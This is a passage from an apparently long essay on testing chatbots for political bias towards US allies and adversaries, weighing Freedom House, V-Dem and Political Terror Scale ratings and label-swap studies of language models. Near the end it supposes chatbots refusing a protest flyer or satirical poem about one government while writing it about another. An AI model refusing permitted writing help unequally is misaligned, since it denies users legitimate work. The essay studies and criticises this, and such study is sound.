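Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Free countries may vote with the United States because they are free, for instance on resolutions about human rights. If Freedom House detects their freedom better than Polity does, its accurate ratings will look like favouritism. Steiner thought this very unlikely to explain his own results, because he found the pattern with several indices and several measures of closeness, some of which have little to do with democracy. The objection is harder to dismiss for Royce's results, which rest on one index and two measures.

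A further check compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of any permanent differences between countries. The effect of closeness to the United States was still 59% as large as the effect of democracy, compared with 62% in the main analysis. This is Royce's best evidence, but it is weakened because countries tend to change their politics and their allies at the same time, as much of Eastern Europe did after 1989.

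Royce and Steiner disagree about the trend. In Royce's data, the effect of closeness grew from 41% of the effect of democracy in 1972–1991 to 70% in 1992–2013 and 84% in 2014–2018. Steiner found weaker evidence after the Cold War than during it. Their periods overlap only partly, but Royce's second period includes most of Steiner's later years, so the difference in dates can't fully explain the disagreement.

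Royce's percentages are ratios, so they can rise because their denominators fall. Many governments now hold multi-party elections while restricting the press and the courts. Polity's measures of competition may therefore track freedom less closely than they did when most dictators allowed no opposition. The effect of democracy in Royce's equation would then shrink, and alliance would seem more important even if Freedom House had not become more biased.

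V-Dem would be an obvious second benchmark, but Royce rejects it as biased towards the United States, partly because in 2024 it gave Qatar, an absolute monarchy, 8 out of 100 for liberal democracy and Russia only 6. Scores this low are uncertain by about 1 or 2 points, so V-Dem was hardly claiming that Qatar is more democratic. Anyone who rejects an index because its scores look wrong is also assuming that they already know the right ones.

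### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

Another dispute is about how democracy has changed over time. Freedom House and V-Dem both report that it has declined around the world. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide* (2026) notes that, by Freedom House's count, 2025 was the 20th consecutive year of decline and 54 countries got worse. Daniel Treisman and other political scientists had argued that the decline was weaker than usually claimed. Little and Meng went further and asked whether the experts' standards had changed.

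They collected indicators that need little judgement. Governing parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists were going to prison, but fewer were being murdered.

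Little and Meng combined 12 such indicators into an index. It went on rising slowly after 2000, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell modestly. They suggest that heavy news coverage of democratic decline may have made experts harsher. In their model, the change in the average score is

change in score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's statistical model can't correct for this, because all the experts share the bias.

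Little and Meng claim that the evidence for a large worldwide decline in democracy is weak, not that democracy is safe. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), part of a later exchange, they say all sides agree that backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

Knutsen and colleagues reply that the index misses how elected leaders now weaken democracy. It mostly covers elections, and countries that are far from fully democratic get top marks on many of its indicators. At least a quarter of the indicators are also missing for 43% of the country-years. Gorokhovskaia gives an example of how a simple count can mislead. In Russia, 31 journalists were murdered before 2010 and only six afterwards, while independent media disappeared.

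Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts. If pessimism were lowering the scores, they should fall nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries had a clear decline in electoral democracy, 11 had a clear improvement, and more than 100 had no significant change. Experts can also revise their old scores, and those who had become more pessimistic might lower them. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any score from 2019 onwards, and the changes were not systematically downward. This second test is weaker, since an expert may become harsher without revising old scores.

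Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked about half of the experts about this world trend first, to put it in their minds before they rated their own country. The others rated their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31 on average and the second at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

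The experts also rated the trend in restaurant quality in their country. Those who had first thought about world democracy were more pessimistic about restaurants by 0.08, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can stop a general mood from affecting their judgement on the subject they know best.

That reading is plausible but slightly overstated. The 95% confidence interval for democracy runs from −0.11 to +0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one for restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news. V-Dem published this study of its own experts, and most of the researchers were connected with V-Dem.

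Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, who are close to V-Dem, used observable facts in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) to estimate what expert scores should look like. They found no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. They also found that Freedom House's ratings in particular did not follow the recent pattern.

Much of this dispute matters less for comparisons between countries. If every expert became 5 points harsher between 2010 and 2025, Russia and Saudi Arabia would both lose 5 points, and the difference between them would stay the same. But a comparison of Russia's 2010 and 2025 ratings would be off by 5 points.

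The error cancels out only if it is the same for every country. Experts may have become harsher mainly about countries that feature heavily in news about democratic decline, such as Hungary or the United States. Little and Meng raise a similar concern, since many experts live in the United States and their fears about it may lead them to see the same problems elsewhere. Shared pessimism could then distort comparisons between countries as well as between years.

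### How large is the slant now?

A slant towards American allies best explains the evidence on Freedom House's ratings before 1989. A slant is also likely in the 1990s, though it was probably smaller. For 2001 to 2018, the evidence for a slant comes mainly from Royce's estimates, and the 24-point gap in the example is better read as the high end of the plausible range than as a best guess. None of these studies covers the 100-point totals in the 2026 edition.

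One rough check for favouritism is to compare Freedom House's current scores for American partners with V-Dem's. Freedom House puts the United Arab Emirates 8 points above Iran and Qatar 15 points above it, whereas V-Dem puts both slightly below Iran. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so could differences in what the two indices measure. Iran holds national elections with more than one candidate, which count for more in V-Dem's formula, while Freedom House gives more weight to personal and economic freedoms. Even if favouritism explained the whole difference, the bias would be around 8 to 15 points, and more only if V-Dem also favours the Emirates and Qatar.

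There is less evidence that V-Dem's ratings favour US allies. Knutsen and colleagues cite a study of its corruption ratings, in which experts who strongly supported liberal democracy or free markets were no more likely than other experts to rate liberal or free-market countries as less corrupt. This is evidence against ideological bias in these ratings, but the study did not test whether a country's relations with the United States affected them. The studies of Freedom House do not cover the World Press Freedom Index, so whether it favours US allies remains an open question.

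The possible slant also varies by country. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points, so it can hardly be overrating the country by more than 9. For the comparison with Russia or Iran to be off by more than that, Freedom House would have to be underrating those two countries, but V-Dem also scores them near the bottom of its scale.

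## Are human-rights reports a better basis for comparison?

Human-rights reports describe what governments did to people in a particular year, so they could be a firmer basis for judging a chatbot than experts' overall impressions of a country. The campaigning organisations Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch publish such reports every year, and so does the US State Department. But the State Department treated American allies mildly during the Cold War, and it again softened its account of some partners in its August 2025 edition. All three can also report only the abuses they find.

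### How a report becomes a number

Researchers have to turn human-rights reports into scores before they can compare them with a chatbot's criticism. The best-known method is the Political Terror Scale, which political scientists at Purdue University started in the early 1980s to test whether the United States was breaking its own law by sending aid to governments that violated human rights. They took its five levels from Freedom House's 1980 yearbook, but the scores depend on other organisations' reports.

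At level 1, people live under a secure rule of law and torture is rare. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive, and political murders and brutality may be common. At level 5, terror threatens the whole population.

In *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook*, Haschke (2025) explains that coders assign one of these levels separately to each organisation's report on a country. They count an allegation only if it describes a violation of someone's physical integrity, such as torture, killing, disappearance or arbitrary detention. State agents, or people acting with the state's consent, must have committed the violation inside the state's territory during the year being scored.

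The State Department's reports on 2019 provide examples. A Russian conscript's death at a military base, where his commander had allegedly beaten him, counts towards Russia's score. A killing in Berlin that German prosecutors attributed to Russian intelligence doesn't, because it happened abroad. The disappearance of two journalists counts towards Saudi Arabia's score, but the country's 177 executions don't, because the scale excludes capital punishment.

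Coders then consider how severe the abuses were, how often they happened and how much of the population was at risk. Their rating of frequency often depends on a single word in the report. The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* ranks "reports" of torture as less serious than "widespread" torture, and "systematic" torture as the most serious of the three. A coder who hesitates between two levels has to choose the milder one. At least two coders read each report separately, and their scores match about 80% of the time. They discuss the remaining cases, and a third coder settles any they can't agree on.

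Coders also have to ignore anything they know from other sources, so a massacre that a report omits doesn't affect the score. The project's researchers therefore insist that they score reports rather than countries.

These scores measure the government's own conduct more directly than Freedom House's ratings do, because killings by insurgents or gangs don't count against it. But they can't be used to check a chatbot's answer about censorship or rigged elections, which the scale excludes. They also can't show small differences, since a country's score can only change by a whole level. Because the State Department publishes no report on the United States, a comparison that includes the American government has to use the other two sources.

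### Three scores for the same country

The Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* gives scores for several disputed cases. Its Israel row covers only what Israeli authorities did within the country's pre-1967 borders.

| Conduct | State Department 2023 | State Department 2024 | Amnesty 2023 | Amnesty 2024 | Human Rights Watch 2023 | Human Rights Watch 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
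| Israel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Russia | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ukraine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Israel in the occupied territories | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For 2024, coders scored Israel 4 based on the Amnesty and Human Rights Watch reports and 3 based on the State Department's. The choice of source matters even more when Israel is compared with Russia, which scores two levels worse in the State Department's reports, one level worse in Amnesty's, and the same in Human Rights Watch's. If a chatbot described Russia's treatment of people at home as much more brutal than Israel's, the State Department scores would support it, but the Human Rights Watch scores would suggest that the chatbot favours an American partner.

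The scale also partly fills a gap in the domestic ratings, because its coders score an occupying power's conduct in occupied territory separately. All the available scores for the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine are 5. Israel's conduct in the occupied territories also scores 5, except in the State Department's reports for 2024. But until 2015, the score labelled "Israel" included the occupied territories, so it isn't comparable with later ones.

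### Did the State Department favour allies?

Researchers usually test for bias by comparing the State Department's scores with Amnesty's for the same country and year. Poe, Carey and Vazquez did this for 1976 to 1995 in *How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001). The two scores were identical in about 55% of cases, and on average the State Department's was about a fifth of a level milder.

The Political Terror Scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* extends the comparison to 2012, with 4,853 pairs of scores, of which 58% were identical and 39% were one level apart. Amnesty's score was worse in a quarter of cases and the State Department's in 17%. If every disagreement had been a single level, the average difference would have been only 0.08 of a level.

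These averages combine two periods. Until about 1990, the State Department's scores were consistently milder than Amnesty's. In 1978, the two scores matched in only a quarter of cases, although the department then reported only on countries that received American aid or might receive it. After 1990, the averages converged, and the State Department's eventually became slightly harsher than Amnesty's.

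A milder average doesn't prove favouritism towards allies, because Amnesty may simply be stricter with everyone. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, used the end of the Cold War to separate the two explanations. With the gap defined as the State Department's score minus Amnesty's, their comparison amounts to

effect of being an ally = (allies' gap − other countries' gap) during the Cold War − (allies' gap − other countries' gap) afterwards

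In an invented example, the State Department scored allies 0.4 of a level milder than Amnesty did during the Cold War, and other countries 0.1 milder. If both gaps then disappeared, the effect would be −0.3, because the gap for allies shrank by 0.3 more than the gap for other countries. Amnesty being stricter in general can't produce this result, because that would affect both groups equally.

Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found that being an American ally during the Cold War made a country's State Department reports significantly more favorable relative to Amnesty's. The obvious explanation is that the State Department was lenient toward countries it needed as allies. But the same result could also arise if Amnesty was especially harsh on American allies until 1991 and less so afterward.

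*Watchdog or Lapdog?* (2010), by the same two economists, reports that American strategic interests reduced coverage of allies' abuses in six national newspapers. If a chatbot is trained on old newspapers, its training data may therefore contain less about torture under friendly governments than under hostile ones. Nobody has tested whether this affects chatbots' answers, and Cold War articles are probably a small part of their training data.

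Although the averages converged after 1990, the State Department could still have been biased, since excessive mildness towards partners and excessive harshness towards rivals could cancel out. The Political Terror Scale's researchers therefore compared the State Department and Amnesty scores for each country. The State Department was harsher on Russia, Belarus, Vietnam and Nicaragua, among others, while Amnesty was harsher on Saudi Arabia, Israel, Colombia and West Germany.

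Some of this difference must date from after the Cold War, because the countries on which the State Department was harsher include Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan and Georgia, which became independent only in 1991. But Georgia later became a close American partner, so the list isn't simply made up of adversaries. With 178 countries and 90% confidence intervals, chance alone could produce up to 18 apparent differences. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because it includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, which matter a great deal to the complaint about chatbots.

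Critics saw some of the earlier problems return after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In congressional testimony, the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights (2003) called the State Department's reports sound overall but found serious omissions and distortions in several chapters. It attributed many of them to political expedience and compared them to the reports of the 1980s.

### What changed in August 2025

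The State Department released its human rights reports for 2024 on 12 August 2025. The Trump administration had reportedly removed whole categories, including freedom of expression, gender-based violence, violence against LGBTQ+ people and environmental justice (Ford, 2025, *State Dept. Releases 2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*). New categories included "Life" and "Liberty". According to an internal memo that NPR obtained, the aim was to make the reports more readable.

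Reports on the administration's important partners became much shorter. The previous report on El Salvador had described significant abuses and life-threatening prison conditions, but the new one said there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". The report on Israel did not mention the humanitarian crisis in Gaza.

The missing categories hardly affect the Political Terror Scale, because it never covered censorship or private violence. The softer wording is a bigger problem. Coders can't use outside knowledge of Salvadoran prisons, so they have to give El Salvador a low terror score unless other passages of the report describe abuses. A shorter report can also lower the score, even if everything in it is true, because it gives coders fewer abuses to count.

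Israel's scores moved in the expected direction. Between the reports on 2023 and those on 2024, the State Department's score for Israel improved by one level while Amnesty's worsened by one. The State Department's score for Israel's conduct in the occupied territories also improved, while the other two sources left theirs at 5. The project coded both years' Israel reports in 2025, so a change in coding practice is an unlikely cause. Even so, a one-level change is weak evidence when two coders initially disagree on one report in five. The State Department's score for Russia was 5, the worst possible, in both years, so it can't show whether the new report was harsher.

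The worldwide average barely changed. The Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024) and its figures for the following year imply that the State Department's average went from 2.40 to 2.36, while Amnesty's went from 2.67 to 2.65. But an average is a poor test of favouritism, because lowering the scores of ten partners by one level each would reduce the average for all 198 reports by only 0.05. There were also four more reports than in the previous year, which could account for most of the fall if they covered peaceful places at level 1.

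The direction of the error matters most when comparing the reports with chatbots. Suppose researchers expect 20 points more criticism for each worse level on the scale. If partners' scores improve by one level only because the State Department changed its wording, a chatbot whose criticism stays the same will appear 20 points too harsh on partners. If adversaries' scores don't change, researchers could overlook a chatbot that really was 20 points too harsh on adversaries, because it would seem to treat both groups alike.

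The same problem can spread to other scores. The University of Rhode Island's *URI-based report sheds light on human rights abuses worldwide* (2024) describes an annual report card that grades every country out of 100 using the CIRIGHTS dataset, which covers 24 rights and draws partly on the State Department's reports. The 2024 grades used data for 2022, so if the two-year delay holds, the softened reports would first affect the 2026 grades.

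The scores from Amnesty and Human Rights Watch are therefore a better starting point for researchers who want to know whether chatbots are unfair to American adversaries, though these scores also contain errors. Some scholars argue that organisations such as Amnesty have an incentive to keep reporting bad news because it attracts members and donations. Their coverage is also less complete, with coders scoring 153 Amnesty reports and 104 Human Rights Watch reports for 2024, compared with 198 from the State Department.

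### Abuses that nobody finds

All three publishers can report only the abuses they find out about. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) studied human-rights organisations' reporting from 1986 to 2000 and found that it followed media attention as well as abuses. An organisation with few researchers has good reason to write about countries already in the news, since more people will read its reports. But a reader who judged governments by how much criticism they received would get a distorted picture.

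Differences in access can distort the comparison in a similar way. Suppose the police in an open country commit 50 serious abuses and monitors document 80% of them, or 40. In a closed country, the police commit 150, but monitors can document only 20%, or 30. The closed country appears to have the better record, even though its police committed three times as many abuses. Comparing the three sources wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a government that keeps Amnesty's researchers out of its prisons is unlikely to admit American diplomats or Human Rights Watch.

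This error could favour either side in a comparison of adversaries and partners. Russia and Iran get heavy foreign news coverage, which may make their records look worse than those of less prominent partners such as Bahrain. But Iran and China restrict independent investigators, which would make their records look better. The Political Terror Scale somewhat limits the effect of media attention, because its coders read one annual report per country and ignore the press releases and special investigations published in between.

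Monitors have also become stricter. Scores like these show little improvement in human rights over several decades. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that this is misleading because monitors now look harder for abuses, look in more places and count more kinds of acts as abuses. If the number of abuses in a country falls from 100 to 80 while the share that monitors document rises from 30% to 60%, the documented total rises from 30 to 48, even though the government is behaving better. Fariss uses a statistical model that allows for such changes and concludes that respect for human rights has improved.

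Organisations may apply the stricter standard when they write the reports, or coders may apply it when they score them. *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (Arnon, Haschke and Park, 2023) examines both stages, partly by analysing the reports' language with software. *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural* (Park, Greene and Colaresi, 2020) shows that all three publishers have changed the range of rights they cover, so coders who applied the same rules in 1985 and 2015 were reading quite different documents.

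Stricter standards, like growing pessimism among experts, mainly distort comparisons over time. If a chatbot claimed that a country treated prisoners better than in the 1980s, the raw scores might contradict the claim even if it was true.

### Comparing answers with an expert's account

Researchers can also skip country scores and ask experts to judge the chatbot's answers directly. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) did this for the Media and Journalism Research Center in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. They tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on two topics in each of 15 countries. The topics were, for example, elections and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, and the National Health Service and immigration in Britain.

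For each topic, a local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph account. Other experts then asked the chatbots short, neutral questions in English and local languages. They used the account for orientation and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. A chatbot's overall score was the average of these four scores.

The chatbots scored fairly well. Grok averaged 4.59 overall and Gemini 4.35, while DeepSeek averaged 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63. Egypt tied with Brazil for the highest factual accuracy, at 4.38, so the chatbots were no less accurate about an authoritarian American partner than about democracies. Balance was generally weaker, averaging 3.5 for India and France and 3.38 for Peru.

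The experts' comments reveal more than the scores. Most chatbots correctly described Egypt's elections as tightly controlled, but they varied in how clearly they explained that the authorities disqualify candidates and imprison challengers. They were similarly cautious about the Saudi monarchy's use of coercion. They also left hospital fires out of their accounts of Romanian healthcare, while several described in detail how Egyptian police entrap gay people online. Dragomir and colleagues think the amount of available documentation explains much of this variation. Leniency towards two American partners could explain the caution about Egypt's elections and Saudi coercion, but it fits the other examples less well.

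Differences between countries are hard to interpret because the topics differed too. Britain had the highest neutrality score, 4.69, but it is easier to write neutrally about a health service than about a dictatorship or a demolition campaign. Each country's average for a criterion also seems to rest on only 16 scores, although the researchers put hundreds of prompts per topic to the chatbots. All the averages they quote for individual criteria are multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if each combined a single whole-number score for each of eight chatbots on each of two topics.

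The scoring doesn't measure how harshly a chatbot treats a government. Neutrality and tone make up half of the overall score, so an answer that described torture in bland terms could score higher than an equally accurate one that condemned it. The 15 countries don't include Russia, China, Iran or the United States. To test the usual complaint with this method, researchers would need to ask chatbots about the same topic, such as the treatment of political prisoners, in both adversary and partner countries. They would also need to ask the experts whether each answer was too harsh or too mild for the facts in the baseline.

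## If a chatbot's criticism matches the ratings, is it unbiased?

A chatbot whose criticism matches the ratings may still be biased. It may have learned the ratings or the sources behind them, so it could be repeating the ratings rather than independently confirming them. The ratings may also be slanted, and a chatbot that follows them will share that slant.

### Why agreement can be circular

Freedom House publishes its scores online and news sites repeat them, so a model may have memorised them. It may also have learned from the accompanying country reports, which give the same assessments in words. Even a model trained on neither the scores nor the reports would probably have learned from much of the same news and human-rights reporting that Freedom House's analysts read.

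Relying on the same news isn't a fault in itself, since two careful readers of accurate reports should reach similar conclusions. But if the reports are wrong, both readers will make the same mistake. In simplified form:

expert rating = T + e

chatbot's score = T + e + u

Experts and a chatbot can pick up the same error from their sources. Subtracting the expert rating from the chatbot's score cancels both the country's true freedom and this shared error, leaving only the chatbot's own error. Close agreement therefore shows that the chatbot's own error is small, but the shared error could still be large.

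Songhori is almost certain that V-Dem's data were in the models' training text. He therefore treats agreement with V-Dem as consistency with the experts' consensus, not proof of accuracy.

Circularity can explain only why a chatbot agrees with a rating. It weakens the evidence that chatbots are right about which countries are freer, but not the finding that six models gave the freest countries much lower press freedom scores than the index does. Denney and DiGiuseppe's study also found frequent mismatches with V-Dem, which showed that models do not simply recite the ratings.

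### Does a newer rating solve the problem?

One defence is to use a rating that came out after the model's training data ended. Weidmann and colleagues did this with V-Dem's 2024 release, and claim that it "rules out contamination of the LLMs with actual data".

The later date rules out memorising the new scores, but most new scores are almost the same as the old ones. Suppose a model had memorised Freedom House's previous edition and repeated its scores when asked about 2025. It would be right about Russia, China and Israel, whose scores didn't change. It would be 1 point too high for Iran and 3 points too high for the United States. Its average error for these five countries would be 0.8 points, on scores that range from 9 to 81, even though it had no information about 2025.

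V-Dem's scores are similarly stable. Only the four countries whose Liberal Democracy Index changed significantly in 2025 would clearly show whether a model's assessment was based on that year or the one before.

Using a later rating doesn't solve the problem of shared sources either. To judge what a government did in 2023, a model needs information about 2023, and most of that comes from the kind of reporting that V-Dem's experts also read.

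Comparing changes instead of levels is a harder test, because a model can't pass it just by reflecting a country's general reputation. When Songhori compared changes, the correlation between Claude's scores for the power of society and V-Dem's fell for six of the twelve countries and rose for the other six, including Iran. For France it dropped from 0.87 to 0.40, and for Chile from 0.74 to 0.17. But V-Dem also publishes its historical scores, so a model could have learned the changes from them.

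Agreement between several models doesn't rule out bias either. Songhori used models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and they agreed fairly well on when each country's society had gained or lost power, but he warns that models trained on overlapping text can share a bias. When he translated the prompts for five countries into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic, the average scores moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. However, the models often still reasoned in English, so they may have been drawing on the same English sources.

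Songhori suggests testing models on counterfactual histories. For example, a researcher could describe an imaginary year in which China released its political prisoners and allowed opposition newspapers, then ask the model for a score. If the score hardly changed, the model would be relying on China's reputation. If it rose as much as it did for other countries given the same reforms, the model would be responding to the conduct described. This would test how a model judges the facts it is given, but not whether it has learned the right facts about the real China.

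### What happens when the rating has a slant

Suppose a chatbot follows a rating exactly, with a slope of −0.8:

C = 90 − 0.8S

C is criticism and S is the rating, both from 0 to 100. The rating is right about most countries but scores every US adversary 8 points too low. With T for true conduct and A equal to 1 for an adversary and 0 for any other country, S = T − 8A. Substituting this into the first equation gives

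C = 90 − 0.8T + 6.4A

Experts give an adversary a 12 when it deserves a 20, and the chatbot's criticism of it is 80.4. They give another country the 20 it deserves, and the chatbot's criticism of that country is 74. The chatbot is therefore 6.4 points too harsh on the adversary. But a researcher who sees only the experts' ratings will find both countries exactly on the line relating criticism to ratings, and will measure an alliance effect of zero.

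The same rating can also make a fair chatbot look biased. If criticism followed true conduct, so that C = 90 − 0.8T, the researcher would measure an alliance effect of −6.4 and conclude that the chatbot was too lenient towards adversaries.

In both cases, the correction is

true alliance effect = measured alliance effect + 0.8 × slant

The slant is the number of points by which the rating marks adversaries down relative to other countries. If the measured effect is positive, meaning the chatbot is harsher on adversaries than the ratings justify, correcting for the slant makes the effect larger. Critics who believe the ratings are unfair to Russia, Iran and China therefore have good reason to doubt a study that finds a chatbot unbiased, but not one that finds it too harsh on those countries.

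The next table applies the 8-point correction to Freedom House's 2026 scores. Each gap is the first country's score minus the adversary's, so a negative gap means the adversary has the better score.

| Comparison | Published gap | Gap after adding 8 points to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and China | 83 | 75 |
| United States and Russia | 69 | 61 |
| India and Iran | 52 | 44 |
| Turkey and Iran | 22 | 14 |
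| United Arab Emirates and Iran | 8 | 0 |
| Egypt and Russia | 6 | −2 |
| Saudi Arabia and China | 0 | −8 |
| Bahrain and Russia | 0 | −8 |

Correcting the scores hardly changes the comparisons with democracies. With a slope of −0.8, the published scores support about 55 points more criticism of Russia than of the United States, and the corrected scores support about 49. The corrected scores also still support milder criticism of Turkey than of Iran.

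The comparisons with Egypt and the Gulf monarchies, which matter most for detecting an alliance effect, give different results after the correction. China and Saudi Arabia have the same published score, which supports equal criticism, but after the correction China should get 6.4 points less than Saudi Arabia.

The 8 points are only an example, but Freedom House's and V-Dem's scores for the Emirates and Qatar suggested a possible slant of about 8 to 15 points. Even adding 24 points, roughly the largest estimate from Royce's work on an older scale, would give Russia 36, Iran 34 and China 33, slightly above Turkey's 32 but still far below India's 62. No plausible correction would bring the three governments' scores for their domestic records close to those of the main democracies.

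### Several ratings and countable facts

Researchers can repeat a test with ratings from organizations that have different funders. If the alliance effect is similar whether they use Freedom House, V-Dem or scores based on Amnesty International's reports, American government money is unlikely to explain it. If the results differ, at least one source has a slant or the sources measure different things.

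Reporting each result separately is usually better than averaging the ratings. If adversaries' scores are 8 points too low in one rating and 2 points too low in another, their average score is still 5 points too low. Averaging also hides the disagreement that would have alerted a reader to the problem. Even with different funders, all three publishers may get their information from the same local journalists and activists.

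Countable facts leave less room for a rater's sympathies. A researcher could use the number of journalists in prison, for instance, or whether the authorities barred the main opposition candidate from an election. They also allow a more direct check on a chatbot, because the researcher can ask it for the number and see whether its answers are too high for some governments and too low for others.

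Counting jailed journalists still requires deciding who is a journalist and whether the authorities jailed that person for their work. The count also has to be adjusted for population. If a country of 1.4 billion people holds 100 journalists and one of 1.5 million holds 10, the smaller country has a tenth as many prisoners but more than 90 times as many per person. A low count can also be a sign of successful repression, as with the murders of journalists in Russia.

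The choice of facts can also favour one side. The United States carries out executions, while Russia has had a moratorium on them since the 1990s, so a comparison based on executions alone would make the American government look worse. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing a broad set of facts before they see any chatbot's answers.

### Changing only the country's name

One way to test for bias without ratings is to swap the countries' names in a fixed description of an event. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov and colleagues tried a version of this with 109 historical events from 55 conflicts, each involving two of four countries: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Every event had a neutral description and a statement of each side's view. Four models had to choose one view, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading.

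The researchers first presented the views without labels. They then labelled each view with its country, and finally swapped the labels, so that the American view carried China's name and vice versa. The table shows the results for the 14 events between the United States and China, which each model judged three times.

| Model | Chose US view, no labels | Chose Chinese view, no labels | Chose US view, correct labels | Chose Chinese view, correct labels | "Both incorrect", correct labels | "Both incorrect", swapped labels |
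|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 19% | 71% | 21% | 7% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 14% | 24% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 21% | 24% | 14% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 38% | 14% | 26% | 76% |

Without labels, GPT-4o-mini and the Russian model GigaChat-Max strongly preferred the American view, and GigaChat-Max chose it over the Soviet view in 64% of cases. Qwen and Llama preferred it only slightly. The paper's conclusion that the models have "an explicit bias towards USA" therefore fits the first two models much better than the other two.

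Naming the countries affected the models differently. GigaChat's support for the American view fell from 71% to 14%, and it called the two views equally correct 62% of the time. The wording of each statement was the same, so the labels must have made the difference. Llama became more favourable to the American view, but by only four of its 42 answers.

When Salnikov and colleagues swapped the labels, every model became more likely to reject both views. They suggest the swap may have confused the models, but the models may also have been right to object. In one of the study's examples, the American view of the Greek Civil War mentions the Truman Doctrine, the US policy of supporting governments against communism. A model told that this is the Soviet view has good reason to call it misleading. Rejecting a false label isn't evidence of bias, so swapping names works better with invented events,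 such as Bladon and Bent's aircraft incident.

Preferences between unlabelled statements are hard to interpret too, because one side's statement may be better written. The American statement on Greece presents support for the government as a defence of democracy. The Soviet statement is more guarded, and reports that the Soviet Union "viewed" Western support as interference. Salnikov and colleagues wrote some of the texts with AI models and edited them, so a slant in those models could have affected the texts.

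All ten researchers work at Russian institutions, including Skoltech and Lomonosov Moscow State University. One is also affiliated with Sber AI, part of the bank that develops GigaChat. These affiliations are a reason to check the work, just as Freedom House's funding is a reason to check its ratings, but they don't show that the results are wrong. The paper reports a strong American preference in GigaChat too, and the researchers have released their data.

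A better test would use an invented act that any of the governments could plausibly commit, such as police arresting 40 people at a peaceful rally and holding them for ten days without charge. The researcher would attribute the arrests to Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Britain in turn, tell the chatbot that the facts are established, and ask how serious the abuse is. A second version could extend the detention to a year. A fair chatbot's criticism should depend on the length of the detention and not on the country.

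Such a test would also help researchers interpret a comparison with ratings. Suppose a chatbot judges the same invented arrests more harshly when Russia makes them, but its criticism of real governments shows no alliance effect when compared with a rating. The chatbot and the rating could then share a slant. The invented case couldn't show whether the chatbot is accurate about Russia's actual record, so researchers would need both tests.

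### Which standard should apply?

Even perfect ratings would not fully determine how a chatbot should behave. When a user asks how repressive Iran is, the chatbot's answer is a factual claim, so the right standard is whether its criticism is proportionate to the state's conduct.

Imperfect ratings can support claims about large differences in state conduct, despite the objection that nobody has a neutral measure of it. A chatbot can say with confidence that Iran is much more repressive than Britain, while declining to say whether Iran is more repressive than the Emirates.

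Another objection is that people value different things, so someone who cares more about public order or poverty than about elections may reject a ranking based on political freedom. A chatbot can address this by stating its criterion. It can answer a question about press freedom directly, but if asked which government is "better", it needs to explain what the answer depends on.

Criticism proportional to a country's overall score could also be too lenient on governments with good records. If British police jail a peaceful protester, Britain's score of 92 doesn't excuse it. A chatbot asked about a particular act should judge that act. Identical acts deserve the same criticism whoever commits them, so criticism proportional to the act also treats governments equally.

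Writing requests are different because the opinion belongs to the user. A critic of the Thai king deserves as much help with a satirical poem as a critic of King Charles, and probably needs that help more. Equal treatment is therefore the better standard for deciding whether to help.

The strongest reason for a chatbot to refuse a protest flyer about one government but write the same flyer about another is danger to the user, since distributing it could lead to prison in Riyadh and to no penalty in London. But a chatbot can warn the user and still write the flyer. Refusing would also deny help to exiles and to people demonstrating outside an embassy abroad, who may face little risk.

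Equal treatment might also help a hostile government produce propaganda against a democracy. The sensible limits are on deception and mass production, and a developer can apply them to material about every government.

Any factual claims in a flyer should still be accurate. A chatbot should be as willing to write a flyer against the British prime minister as one against Xi Jinping, but it shouldn't invent political prisoners in Britain to make the two equally harsh.

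A chatbot could also meet the standard by refusing everyone equally often, so a developer that wants to support political expression has to check the overall refusal rate as well as the gap.

When asked questions such as "Do you support this president?", a chatbot can either decline to take sides on any leader or judge all leaders by the same criteria. It would meet neither standard if it declined to take sides on leaders of American partners but condemned leaders of adversaries with similar records.

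### What the published rules imply

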